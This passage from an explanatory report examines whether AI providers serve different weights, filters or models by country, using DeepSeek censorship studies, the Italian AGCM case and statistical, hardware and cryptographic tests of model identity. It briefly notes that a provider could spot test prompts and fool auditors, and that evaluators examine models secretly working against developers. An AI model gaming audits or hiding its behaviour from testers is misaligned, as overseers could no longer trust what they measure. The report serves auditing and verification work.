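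Apple's swap therefore affects the default model and behaviour as well as the choice of models. It doesn't contradict the claim that each model name has one set of weights, because "Apple Intelligence" is a product name, while Qwen and ChatGPT are openly different models. Outside China, Apple lets people select its own models in Shortcuts, an app for automating tasks. If Apple brought that menu to China and used the same label for the China-specific model, one model name would refer to two sets of weights. There is no evidence that Apple has done this, and the function isn't among the first announced for China.

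### Tesla and Samsung

Tesla made a similar swap in its cars. American Teslas offer Grok, but the terms of use Tesla published in China in August 2025 listed two Chinese models instead. Doubao, from ByteDance, would handle commands such as setting the navigation or the temperature, and DeepSeek would handle general conversation.

Samsung had already done the same with its Galaxy S24 phones, released in January 2024. Some of their AI functions used Google's Gemini in most countries and Baidu's Ernie in mainland China. In both cases the American model was unavailable in China and the manufacturer used a domestic supplier, much as the CAC official later advised. Neither company had to train a model for China, which may be why they could offer a substitute more easily than Apple.

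### One company, two products

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, offers a chatbot called Doubao in China. In 2023 it launched Cici, a chatbot with a similar purpose, for users abroad. The two were separate apps with separate accounts.

ByteDance's chatbots Doubao, offered in mainland China, and Cici, offered overseas, at first used models from different developers. In January 2024 ByteDance confirmed that Cici ran on OpenAI's GPT models, which it accessed through Microsoft's Azure. Doubao ran on ByteDance's own models at that time. ByteDance may since have moved Cici to its own models as well.

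This arrangement limits the choice of products in each country, and someone who installs ByteDance's local chatbot gets a different default model depending on the country. The chatbots are also likely to behave differently, but that wouldn't show that ByteDance had adapted one model for two countries.

The separate names make the arrangement easier to see than Apple's. Nobody promised that Doubao and Cici were the same model, so different weights in the two apps don't contradict the claim about model names.

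## DeepSeek's published weights and its filtered service

ByteDance gave its Chinese and foreign users different chatbots. DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, offers one chatbot under almost the same name everywhere. Its main models are open-weight, so outsiders can run them and compare the answers with those from DeepSeek's service, which they can't do with Claude, Gemini or the models in ChatGPT.

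Most comparisons so far use R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. The test questions cover subjects the Chinese government restricts, such as Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. The answers help show whether DeepSeek meets China's content rules through training, filtering or both.

### Four ways to reach the model

A user can get an answer from R1 through:

- DeepSeek's own app or website, with whatever instructions and filters the company adds
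- DeepSeek's API, which runs on the company's servers but bypasses the app
- an outside host, such as the American company Together AI, which downloads the weights and adds its own serving stack
- a private computer, where the owner controls everything around the weights

Suppose someone asks about Tiananmen Square all four ways. If every route produces a refusal, the most likely cause is the weights, since they are the only thing the routes share. If only the app produces a refusal, the cause is probably a filter or a hidden instruction. If the app and the API produce refusals but the other two routes produce answers, the cause is probably something on DeepSeek's servers.

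The comparison works only if all four routes use the same weights. R1 has 671 billion weights, far too many for a laptop, so DeepSeek also released six small "distilled" models. It made these by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples to pass on R1's abilities. When Fortune (2025) ran one on a MacBook, it answered questions about Tiananmen and the repression of the Uyghurs, though not about whether Xi Jinping had done anything bad. Because the laptop was running a different model, the test doesn't show whether R1 itself is less censored when run locally. Outsiders also can't confirm that DeepSeek's servers use the exact weights it published.

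### Answers that disappear

DeepSeek's chatbot sometimes starts displaying an answer to a sensitive question and then removes it. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* describes this happening in tests on subjects like Tiananmen and the 2019 Hong Kong protests. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) attributes the deletions to filters on DeepSeek's servers that monitor both questions and answers.

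When DeepSeek's service deletes an answer that is already on the screen, software other than the model must be removing it, because a model only adds tokens to the end of a text. The part that appeared also shows that the weights could produce that text.

For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics taken from articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. DeepSeek's API rejected four prompts with the error "Content Exists Risk" and returned a blank for eight more, 1.9% in total. The error almost certainly came from a filter, while the blanks could have come from a filter or a technical fault.

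A filter can also block questions that have nothing to do with politics. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested models on companies' annual reports. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Three sets of weights are unlikely to produce the same five refusals by chance, so a shared filter is a good explanation. Such refusals occurred in only 18 of 23,736 attempts across eight Chinese companies' models. According to the study, a refusal rate is valid only for the exact service tested.

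It is unclear how much stricter the app is than the API. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used the API to monitor DeepSeek's chatbot because informal checks suggested that the two behaved alike. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that Chinese companies' web chatbots censored many questions that the same models answered when run locally. The gap was especially large for Alibaba's QwQ, but they gave no censorship rates for the chatbots.

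### Censorship that stays in the weights

Some censorship persists when DeepSeek's models run outside its own servers. WIRED's *Here’s How DeepSeek Censorship Actually Works* (2025) describes tests in DeepSeek's app, on Together AI and on a WIRED computer. According to TechCrunch's *No, DeepSeek isn’t uncensored if you run it locally*, WIRED found censorship in both the app and the model's training. The local copy's written reasoning included a reminder to avoid mentioning events like the Cultural Revolution. WIRED may have run a distilled model locally, which would make that result weaker evidence about R1 itself.

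Naseh and colleagues provide much more evidence. They collected questions on subjects censored in China, some written by GPT-4o and others posted on Twitter and Reddit, and removed every question that any of three American models flagged as unsafe. This control matters because a high refusal rate alone doesn't prove political censorship. IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026) repeats a claim that R1 refused or deflected about 85% of sensitive prompts. But when Naseh and colleagues tried an older set of 1,156 prompts about China, OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them. Many of the prompts asked for help with something harmful, which most models would decline.

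From the remaining questions, the researchers kept the 10,030 that R1 censored, so R1's censorship rate on this set is 100% by design. To measure how common the censorship was, they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects and more than 90% of the questions on 86. It censored two-thirds of the questions on the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic campaign.

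Outright refusals made up 2.7% of the censored answers in the larger set. The rest were stock replies that praised China or repeated its official position. When asked for the historical background to Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. In both refusals and stock replies, R1 omitted the reasoning it normally writes first.

These are the rates by model and route:

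| Model and route | Questions | Censored |
|---|---|---|
| R1, from the published weights | 2,880 in English on 96 sensitive subjects | More than 90% |
| R1, through DeepSeek's API | 646 in Chinese | 1.9% blocked or blank, 11.1% off topic |
| DeepSeek-V3, on Microsoft's Azure | The 10,030 that R1 censored | 13.4% |
| Six distilled models, on the researchers' chips | The same 10,030 | 0.15% to 0.30% |

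The two R1 rates are not comparable. Qiu and colleagues counted an answer as off topic only if R1's reasoning contained the topic's words and the answer contained none of them. A reply that repeated Beijing's position on Taiwan would have passed their test and failed the other one. Their control was also small, with only 20 topics unrelated to China. None produced a blocked or off-topic answer, but if the true off-topic rate were 11% for these topics too, a sample of 20 would still contain no off-topic answers about one time in ten.

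DeepSeek-V3 is an earlier general-purpose model that DeepSeek used in making R1. Its censorship rate is lower partly because the researchers chose questions that R1 had failed, and almost any other model would do better on those. But R1 also censored more than 90% of the new questions, so the difference between the models is probably real.

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu compared four Chinese models with five Western ones on 145 political questions. They caution that Chinese models may differ partly because they learn from Chinese texts, according to Investor.bg's *Китайските AI чатботове цензурират политически чувствителни въпроси*. This could explain a general slant, but it doesn't explain well why R1 gave stock replies with no reasoning much more often than V3 did. Those replies look more like the result of specific examples in R1's later training.

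Training a model to censor a subject may take very few examples. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples and trained a small Qwen model on the combined set. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science stayed about the same. It also censored other Chinese political subjects that weren't in the added examples, so a developer who trains a model to avoid one subject may restrict more than intended.

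### Slanted and evasive answers

The same weights can produce more censorship in one language than in another. When Naseh and colleagues translated their 10,030 questions, R1 censored 99.6% in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. Users in Iran and Korea who ask in their own languages could therefore get different answers from the same weights, even if DeepSeek treated both countries the same.

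The form of the censorship also varies by language. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that 23% of political answers in Chinese avoided the request without openly refusing it, for example by directing the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. A test that counted only refusals would miss much of the censorship in Chinese.

Other answers are wrong. Pan and Xu asked their questions in both English and Chinese and used neutral subjects as a control. DeepSeek's answers were inaccurate 22% of the time, compared with at most 10% for the non-Chinese models. According to Forsal.pl's *Chińskie vs. zachodnie AI*, one of the Chinese models described Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

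*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small test in which R1 scored 0 out of 10 on Taiwan's status in both Chinese and English. An earlier DeepSeek model had scored 5 out of 10 in Chinese. R1's reasoning included a reminder to convey the One China principle accurately. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found little difference between the two languages, using 190 questions on Chinese history and politics. iHLS reports that DeepSeek's answers consistently reflected Communist Party narratives in both languages.

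DeepSeek's newer models show the same pattern. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures how often models comply with requests involving different kinds of political claims. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests but only 18% of those involving criticism of China, even though the criticism came from mainstream news and human rights reports. The gap was 55 percentage points for the larger V4 Pro. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the criticism of China than with the harmless requests, so general caution about politics doesn't explain DeepSeek's results. The benchmark doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the weights.

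### Versions retrained by other companies

Anyone with enough computing power can change published weights. The American search company Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. It then trained R1 further on these prompts and released the result as R1-1776. Naseh and colleagues asked this model their 10,030 questions through Perplexity's API and found no censored answers.

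The retrained model seems to have been less accurate, though. The researchers found a way to make the original R1 answer the same questions, then asked two OpenAI models to judge 600 pairs of answers. GPT-4.1 considered the original R1 more factual in 58% of the pairs, and o3 did so in 62.5%. Both margins are too large to be chance, although the judges were AI models and could have been wrong too. In one case, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests.

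According to *Six misconceptions about large language models*, another group instead identified the weights most closely associated with censorship and removed them. The group reported that its model answered sensitive questions and largely kept its benchmark scores.

These changes affect only people who use the new versions, such as R1-1776, which has different weights and a different name. DeepSeek's app still uses DeepSeek's own weights and filters.

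### Users inside and outside China

DeepSeek's terms of use allow its service to differ between countries. DeepSeek (2026) states that functions "may also vary in different jurisdictions" and reserves the right to use "risk filtering mechanisms" to meet legal requirements. It doesn't specify which functions vary or where the filters apply. In the UK, DeepSeek's *DSeek Terms of Use* (2026) has nearly the same wording but calls the service "DSeek", a branding difference that isn't evidence of a different model.

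No published study appears to have compared DeepSeek's answers for users inside and outside China. Such a study would need to use the same language in both places, as the Korean and Farsi results show. DeepSeek might filter its domestic service more strictly, but it also filters political content for foreign users. Its API blocked some of the prompts used by Qiu and colleagues, who work at an American university.

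### What DeepSeek promised Italy

In January 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek would launch the first "country-specific version" of its chatbot, for Italy (carried by The Star as *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe*, 2026). The report followed an agreement between DeepSeek and the AGCM, Italy's competition authority, but the agreement is much narrower than "country-specific version" implies.

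The AGCM opened a case in April 2025 because DeepSeek gave Italians too little warning about hallucinations, the false or invented statements chatbots sometimes produce. The only notices were in English and described answers as AI-generated and "for reference only". Italians could still use the website at the time, although DeepSeek had withdrawn its app from Italian stores after January 29, 2025.

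DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025) lists the commitments it offered:

| Commitment | Who would see or use it |
|---|---|
| A permanent warning below the chat box to check answers | Anyone who writes in Italian, in any country |
| An extra warning on medical, legal and financial answers | Anyone who asks in Italian |
| Full terms of use in Italian | Anyone with an Italian internet address |
| Fewer hallucinations, through better training data, further training and web search | Not limited to Italy |

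In its decision of December 16, 2025, AGCM (2025) accepted these commitments and made them binding, without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law. The AGCM also called the Italian terms of use the site's first national customisation anywhere in the world. That phrase probably led to talk of an Italian chatbot, but the AGCM didn't mention a separate Italian model.

DeepSeek promised to "tailor" its model with specially written questions and answers, to prevent breaches of consumer law. Training on these would change the weights. But the AGCM understood the commitment as reducing the average number of hallucinations in DeepSeek's models generally, so it most naturally means that DeepSeek would improve the model everyone uses.

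DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out the commitments or risk a fine of up to €10 million. The South China Morning Post found a longer warning on the Italian site in early January. On April 30, the AGCM announced in *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) that DeepSeek had added permanent warnings in Italian. DeepSeek also had to send the authority a progress report, which doesn't appear to be public. No published figures show whether users in Italy or elsewhere now get fewer hallucinations from DeepSeek because of the agreement. Fang Liang of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI had expected a reduction in hallucinations to be harder to guarantee than the changes to the website.

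### How a national rule reaches everyone

A company can apply a filter in one country and not in another, as X did with Grok's images, but a restriction trained into weights that everyone shares applies in every country. A historian in Nairobi who runs the original R1 on a rented server in Germany avoids DeepSeek's service and its filters, but if she asks about Taiwan's independence movement, she will probably still get Beijing's position.

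China's rules apply to services offered to the public in China, so they didn't require DeepSeek to give a historian in Kenya the same answer. She gets it because DeepSeek published a model with the restriction already in its weights. The company may have found it cheaper to train and maintain one model than two, or it may have wanted the same answers everywhere. The tests can't distinguish between these motives.

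Identical weights can therefore spread one country's rules to other countries. The Italian agreement could also have this effect. If DeepSeek trains its shared model to invent fewer legal rules or medical facts, users in Brazil will benefit too, although the Italian warning below the chat box will appear only to people who write in Italian.

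## How outsiders can test whether the weights are the same

Outsiders can compare DeepSeek's service with their own copy of the model, but they have no copy of Claude, Gemini or the models in ChatGPT. They can send these models the same questions from different countries and test whether the answers differ by more than chance, but proving that the weights match requires the provider's cooperation.

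### Names and single answers

Asking a model what it is can't establish which weights are in use, because the reply depends on the model's training and on the system prompt, which the provider controls. If a company served a special version in Dubai, it could instruct that version to call itself GPT-6.2, and users in Dubai and Berlin would get the same reply. A wrong reply doesn't prove that the provider swapped the weights either, because a model can pick up another model's name from its training data.

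A reseller can also serve a different model from the one it advertises. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 24 endpoints (addresses that accept requests for a model) run by "shadow APIs", which are unofficial resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with a database of known models' answers. Two resellers' "GPT-5" resembled the Chinese models GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3. A tester who buys access from such a reseller in one country and from OpenAI in another could mistake the reseller's fake model for a national version of the real one.

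Comparing one answer from each country is also unreliable. Thinking Machines got varying answers from one model even with sampling switched off, so different answers don't prove that the weights differ. Nor does a match prove that they are the same, since almost any model will name Paris as the capital of France.

### Comparing many answers

A better approach is to collect many answers from each place and test whether they could come from the same probability distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a widely used version of this test in *Model Equality Testing*. Like any statistical test, it can raise a false alarm when the distributions are the same, or miss a real difference. The test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference.

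The test first measures how similar pairs of answers to the same prompt are, by counting the positions at which both have the same token or character. It then combines three averages into a distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy:

distance = similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B

Suppose two answers from Berlin match at 40% of positions on average, two from Dubai also match at 40%, and an answer from Berlin matches one from Dubai at 34%. The distance is 0.40 + 0.40 − (2 × 0.34) = 0.12. If the answers in both cities came from the same distribution, mixed pairs would match about as often as same-city pairs, and the distance would be close to zero.

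A permutation test checks whether chance could explain the distance of 0.12 between the two cities' answers. The tester pools the answers, divides them at random into two groups and recalculates the distance, repeating this 1,000 times. Suppose 12 of the random divisions give a distance of 0.12 or more. The p-value is 0.012, below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the tester concludes that the two distributions differ.

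In simulations by Gao and colleagues, with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models with rounded weights or watermarked text. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected a small amount of extra training more than half the time, even when the model was trained on code and tested with prompts from Wikipedia. The test might therefore detect a version trained on one country's laws from answers that have nothing to do with law.

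The researchers then tested 31 endpoints that nine companies used to serve Meta's open-weight Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that didn't match those from Meta's published weights at either of two common precisions. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

This doesn't prove that the 11 endpoints had retrained models, because a host can also change the output distribution by rounding the weights, adding a watermark or making a mistake in the sampling software.

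### Newer and more sensitive tests

Some APIs return the logarithm of each likely token's probability along with the answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" repeatedly and compared the average values for the first token of the reply. The method could detect one extra training step. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned these values.

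The researchers also monitored 189 endpoints over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but two were at Microsoft's four, including one on GPT-4o. The method can't show whether a change came from new weights, new chips or new software.

Adapters were harder to detect than ordinary training. After 256 training steps on a small Qwen model, an adapter had changed the weights about 1/250 as much as ordinary training had. An adapter made for one country would be easier to detect if its developer trained it long enough to noticeably change the model's answers.

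A second method, from *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text of the reply. It uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, such a prompt might produce "yes" half the time and "no" the other half. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then always gives the same token. Chauvin and colleagues found such prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints. Over 23 days, they saw lasting changes on eight of the 53 endpoints they monitored. One of these changes matched a public notice from the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a larger one.

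The tests left out endpoints that cost more than 50 cents per million tokens on average, so it is unclear how well the method works on the most expensive models. Different hardware can also break a tie, so the method is better at detecting a change than at explaining it.

In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) asked models for random numbers and strings. Models are bad at producing random output, and each has its own biases, such as favouring certain digits. A classifier can learn these biases and identify the model, even if a provider sends only some requests to a substitute.

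Zhang and colleagues reported good detection rates, but only for pairs of models different enough to distinguish. They excluded 54 of the 272 pairs, many of which were closely related models. A version of Claude with light extra training for one country would be closely related to the original, so the published rates may overstate how well the test would detect it.

They also compared hosts of the same open-weight model and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs. They attributed the differences to rounded weights and low-level software. A statistically significant difference between outputs in Berlin and Dubai would therefore be weak evidence of a separately trained model.

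*API-TAIL* (2026) deals with this problem of false alarms. Honest hosts choose different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, and these choices tend to shift all of a host's answers together. A substitute model produces individual answers to which the claimed model assigns very low probability. The test scores each answer using a copy of the claimed model, adjusts for the overall shift and counts the answers that remain unlikely. At 26 honest endpoints, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%.

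*API-TAIL* recalibrated an older test, model equality testing, to tolerate the same honest variation as its own new test. The older test then missed every case in which a substitute model wrote 10% of a set of short answers. With users' default settings, the new test also never caught an older release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform, when that release wrote 10% of the answers.

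These are the main results. The tests faced different kinds of change, so the figures don't rank them.

| Test | What the tester needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of answers | Text from both places | 77.4% median power with about 250 answers |
| Log probabilities | An API that returns them | 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect |
| Tied first tokens | The first word of each reply | 0.90 on the same scale |
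| Random strings | Text from a trusted source and from the suspect one | 85% power with 80 requests when a substitute answers 30% of them |
| *API-TAIL* | Text, plus the claimed model's weights | At least 69% power in 13 of 16 settings with 200 requests when a substitute answers 10% of them |

Outsiders can't use *API-TAIL* on Claude or ChatGPT, because they have no copy of the weights. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) has the same limit, because it checks where an API's answers rank among the answers a local copy would give. The other methods can compare answers from two countries directly, using one country's answers as the reference.

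A provider that wanted to deceive testers could recognise their prompts and use the expected model only for those. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concluded that no software-based method was reliable against a determined provider. Keeping test material secret can help, and *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes that a trusted auditor hold this material and check the summaries of a model's reasoning that ordinary users see.

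### How many answers a country comparison needs

Many comparisons between countries concern a simple rate, such as how often an assistant answers a sensitive question instead of declining. Suppose the true rate is 50% in Germany and 55% in the Emirates. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of answers needed from each country is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

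The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle term measures how much single answers vary by chance. The last term squares the gap between the rates, so halving the gap to 2.5 points roughly quadruples the required sample to about 6,270 answers per country.

Ten countries make 45 pairs. If all ten had the same rate and the tester used the 5% threshold for every pair, an average of 2.25 pairs would still appear to differ. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.11%. The first number in the formula then rises from 1.96 to about 3.26, and each country needs about 3,350 answers.

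The tester can save money by choosing one country as a reference and comparing the other nine with it. These nine comparisons require only about 2,600 answers per country, but the tester no longer directly compares, say, India with Brazil.

These figures assume that every answer is an independent draw. Asking one question 1,560 times measures only that question, and when many questions are each asked several times, answers to the same question tend to be similar. In their study of legal assumptions, Wang and Suresh accounted for this by resampling whole prompts and models instead of treating each answer as separate evidence.

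If the test finds no difference, the provider may still be serving the countries different weights. With 1,560 answers from each country, the test would almost certainly detect a gap of 20 points but would usually miss a gap of one point.

### What else could make two countries differ

Even a large and repeatable difference has several possible causes:

| Cause | How it could mislead | How to check |
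|---|---|---|
| Trials on some users | More testers in one country happen to get a new version | Compare several accounts within each country |
| Hidden prompts and memory | The app adds the user's country or old chats to the input | Use the API with an exact model ID, or new accounts with memory off |
| Hardware | Data centres use different chips or precision | Send requests from both countries to the same server region, where possible |
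| Filters | A classifier blocks an answer or passes the request to another model | Count refusals, errors and changes of model separately |
| Changes over time | The provider updates something between the two tests | Alternate between countries within the same hour |
| Virtual private networks | Traffic takes an unexpected route | Use computers in each country, or several networks |

The choice of virtual private network can seriously distort a comparison between countries. *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) loaded web pages through several such networks in each of 14 countries. In eight of those countries, the choice of network significantly changed which countries' servers delivered the pages. A tester who used one network for France and another for Italy could mistake a difference between the networks for a difference between the countries.

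Comparing accounts within one country gives testers a baseline. If two accounts in Berlin differ from each other as much as either differs from an account in Dubai, the tester has found ordinary variation. The tester has reason to look for a country-specific cause only if the Berlin accounts differ more from the Dubai account than from each other.

The tester can also test the effects of the user's country and the server's country separately. Someone in Madrid could use one Amazon account to send identical prompts to the same model in two named regions. Only the region would change, so any difference would come from the servers. To test whether the user's country matters, the tester would send requests from accounts in two countries to one region.

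Neither design would detect special treatment that exists only in a consumer app, or show whether a difference between two server regions came from different weights or different chips.

### Studies that varied language or location

Wang and Suresh changed the language of a question rather than the country it came from. One annotator labelled 2,520 answers by which country's rules each assumed, and a second annotator agreed on 83% of a sample of 150. The percentages given earlier come from tests in which the models had to give a single answer. Without added instructions, models often compared countries or stayed general, but the pattern was the same, with the four American models applying US rules to 29.2% of the English prompts and China's to 42.9% of the Chinese ones. Wang and Suresh warn that their study measured the behaviour of deployed products and can't isolate the weights.

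A larger audit, *Same question, different history* (2026), sent 1,380 prompts to 11 models five times each in June 2026 and collected about 75,900 answers. It looked at how language and national identity affect models' accounts of history. All the requests went through one commercial routing service, so the results can't show whether a provider treats users in different countries differently.

Col and Chan came closer by changing only the country named in the input, but they didn't send requests from those countries. They also replaced the country with the word "Unknown". Llama 3.1-8B sometimes treated this as a place and wrote about "Unknown locals". Such references appeared in up to 2.86% of answers, compared with 0.04% when the input had no location field. An app could therefore change a model's answers by adding an empty profile, even without revealing the user's country.

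No published study appears to have changed only the user's actual country while keeping the language, model ID, account type and request time the same. Reporters tested Grok from both the UK and the US, but not as a controlled comparison.

A provider could determine a user's country from either their billing details or their internet address. *State of AI* (2026), a study of how people use models through OpenRouter, used billing country because locations based on internet addresses are often imprecise. A careful study of model weights would test both signals, first by keeping the account and changing the internet address, then by keeping the address and changing the billing country. The second step requires payment methods from several countries, which makes the study harder to run.

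### Published fingerprints and attested hardware

A provider could help by publishing a cryptographic hash of each model's weights, which is a short code calculated from the weights file. Changing even one weight would give a different code, and nobody could work out the weights from it. If OpenAI published a hash for GPT-6.2, anyone with access to a server in Abu Dhabi could check whether the weights file there was the same.

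A hash alone wouldn't show which file the server used to answer a question. The hash would also need to cover any adapter, since a company could load the published file and then add a country-specific adapter. A mismatch wouldn't prove that the company had retrained the model, because rounding the weights also changes the hash.

Hardware attestation can show whether a running server has loaded the weights that match the hash. Some processors have a protected area and can sign a statement about the code and data loaded into it. The user's software checks the signature against the chip maker's key. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* considers this the most robust defence against a provider that swaps models in software. But outsiders can interpret the signed statement only if they can verify the hash of the weights and inspect the serving software, which would have to be open source.

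If answers in Berlin and Abu Dhabi came with valid statements containing the same hash, those answers would have come from the same weights, assuming that the chip is secure and its maker is honest. The statements wouldn't cover requests sent to ordinary servers or show what a router or classifier outside the protected area did. Users in the two cities could still get different answers if their system prompts differed.

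### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A provider can also attach a mathematical proof that particular weights produced an answer. With a zero-knowledge proof, it can do so without revealing the weights. The user doesn't have to trust the provider or a chip maker, but the proof takes a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. In their work on log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues describe a 2024 system called zkLLM that took several minutes for a language model with 13 billion weights.

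TOPLOC has much lower overhead because it uses a kind of hash that gives similar codes for similar inputs, though the provider still has to take part. *DiFR* (2025) describes an approach for a verifier who has a trusted copy of the model. The provider and verifier use the same random seed, the number that determines the random choices in sampling. The verifier can then check individual tokens instead of comparing whole distributions, as long as the check allows for small rounding differences.

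A valid proof would establish that the weights behind a published code had produced an answer from a given input. Outsiders could use such proofs to compare countries only if the provider used the same code in all of them. The proof wouldn't show that the input contained only what the user had typed, so it could be valid even if a hidden instruction to avoid criticising the government had shaped the answer.

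### Inspection from inside

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work within an AI company and can see some of its internal systems. They could compare the weights without the company having to publish them or attach a proof to every answer. An evaluator with access to servers in several regions could calculate the hash of each weight file, look for adapters and read the routing rules. If the routing software sent requests from Emirati ministries to a separate model, the evaluator might see this in the rules even if no statistical test could detect it.

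Anthropic has given six people from METR, a non-profit evaluator, office space and access to internal tools. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish its findings without approval, but Anthropic can require limited redactions, such as removing some details of model architecture. A statement that the weight files in two regions had matching hashes wouldn't need to reveal such details.

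In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, the firms can get saved versions of models, source code and monitoring systems. This access is useful for checking weights, but the firms have other assignments. Apollo, for example, is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. None of the four claims it is examining concerns users' countries. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they cover training, safety tests, internal use and whether anyone could detect such behaviour.

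Critics also consider the access too narrow. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to and can withhold information for security reasons. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

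Under these limits, if an engineer told Apollo about a national version of ChatGPT during an inspection of weights, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal. Checking the files directly would avoid relying on an employee's account, but the result would apply only to the servers and dates examined.
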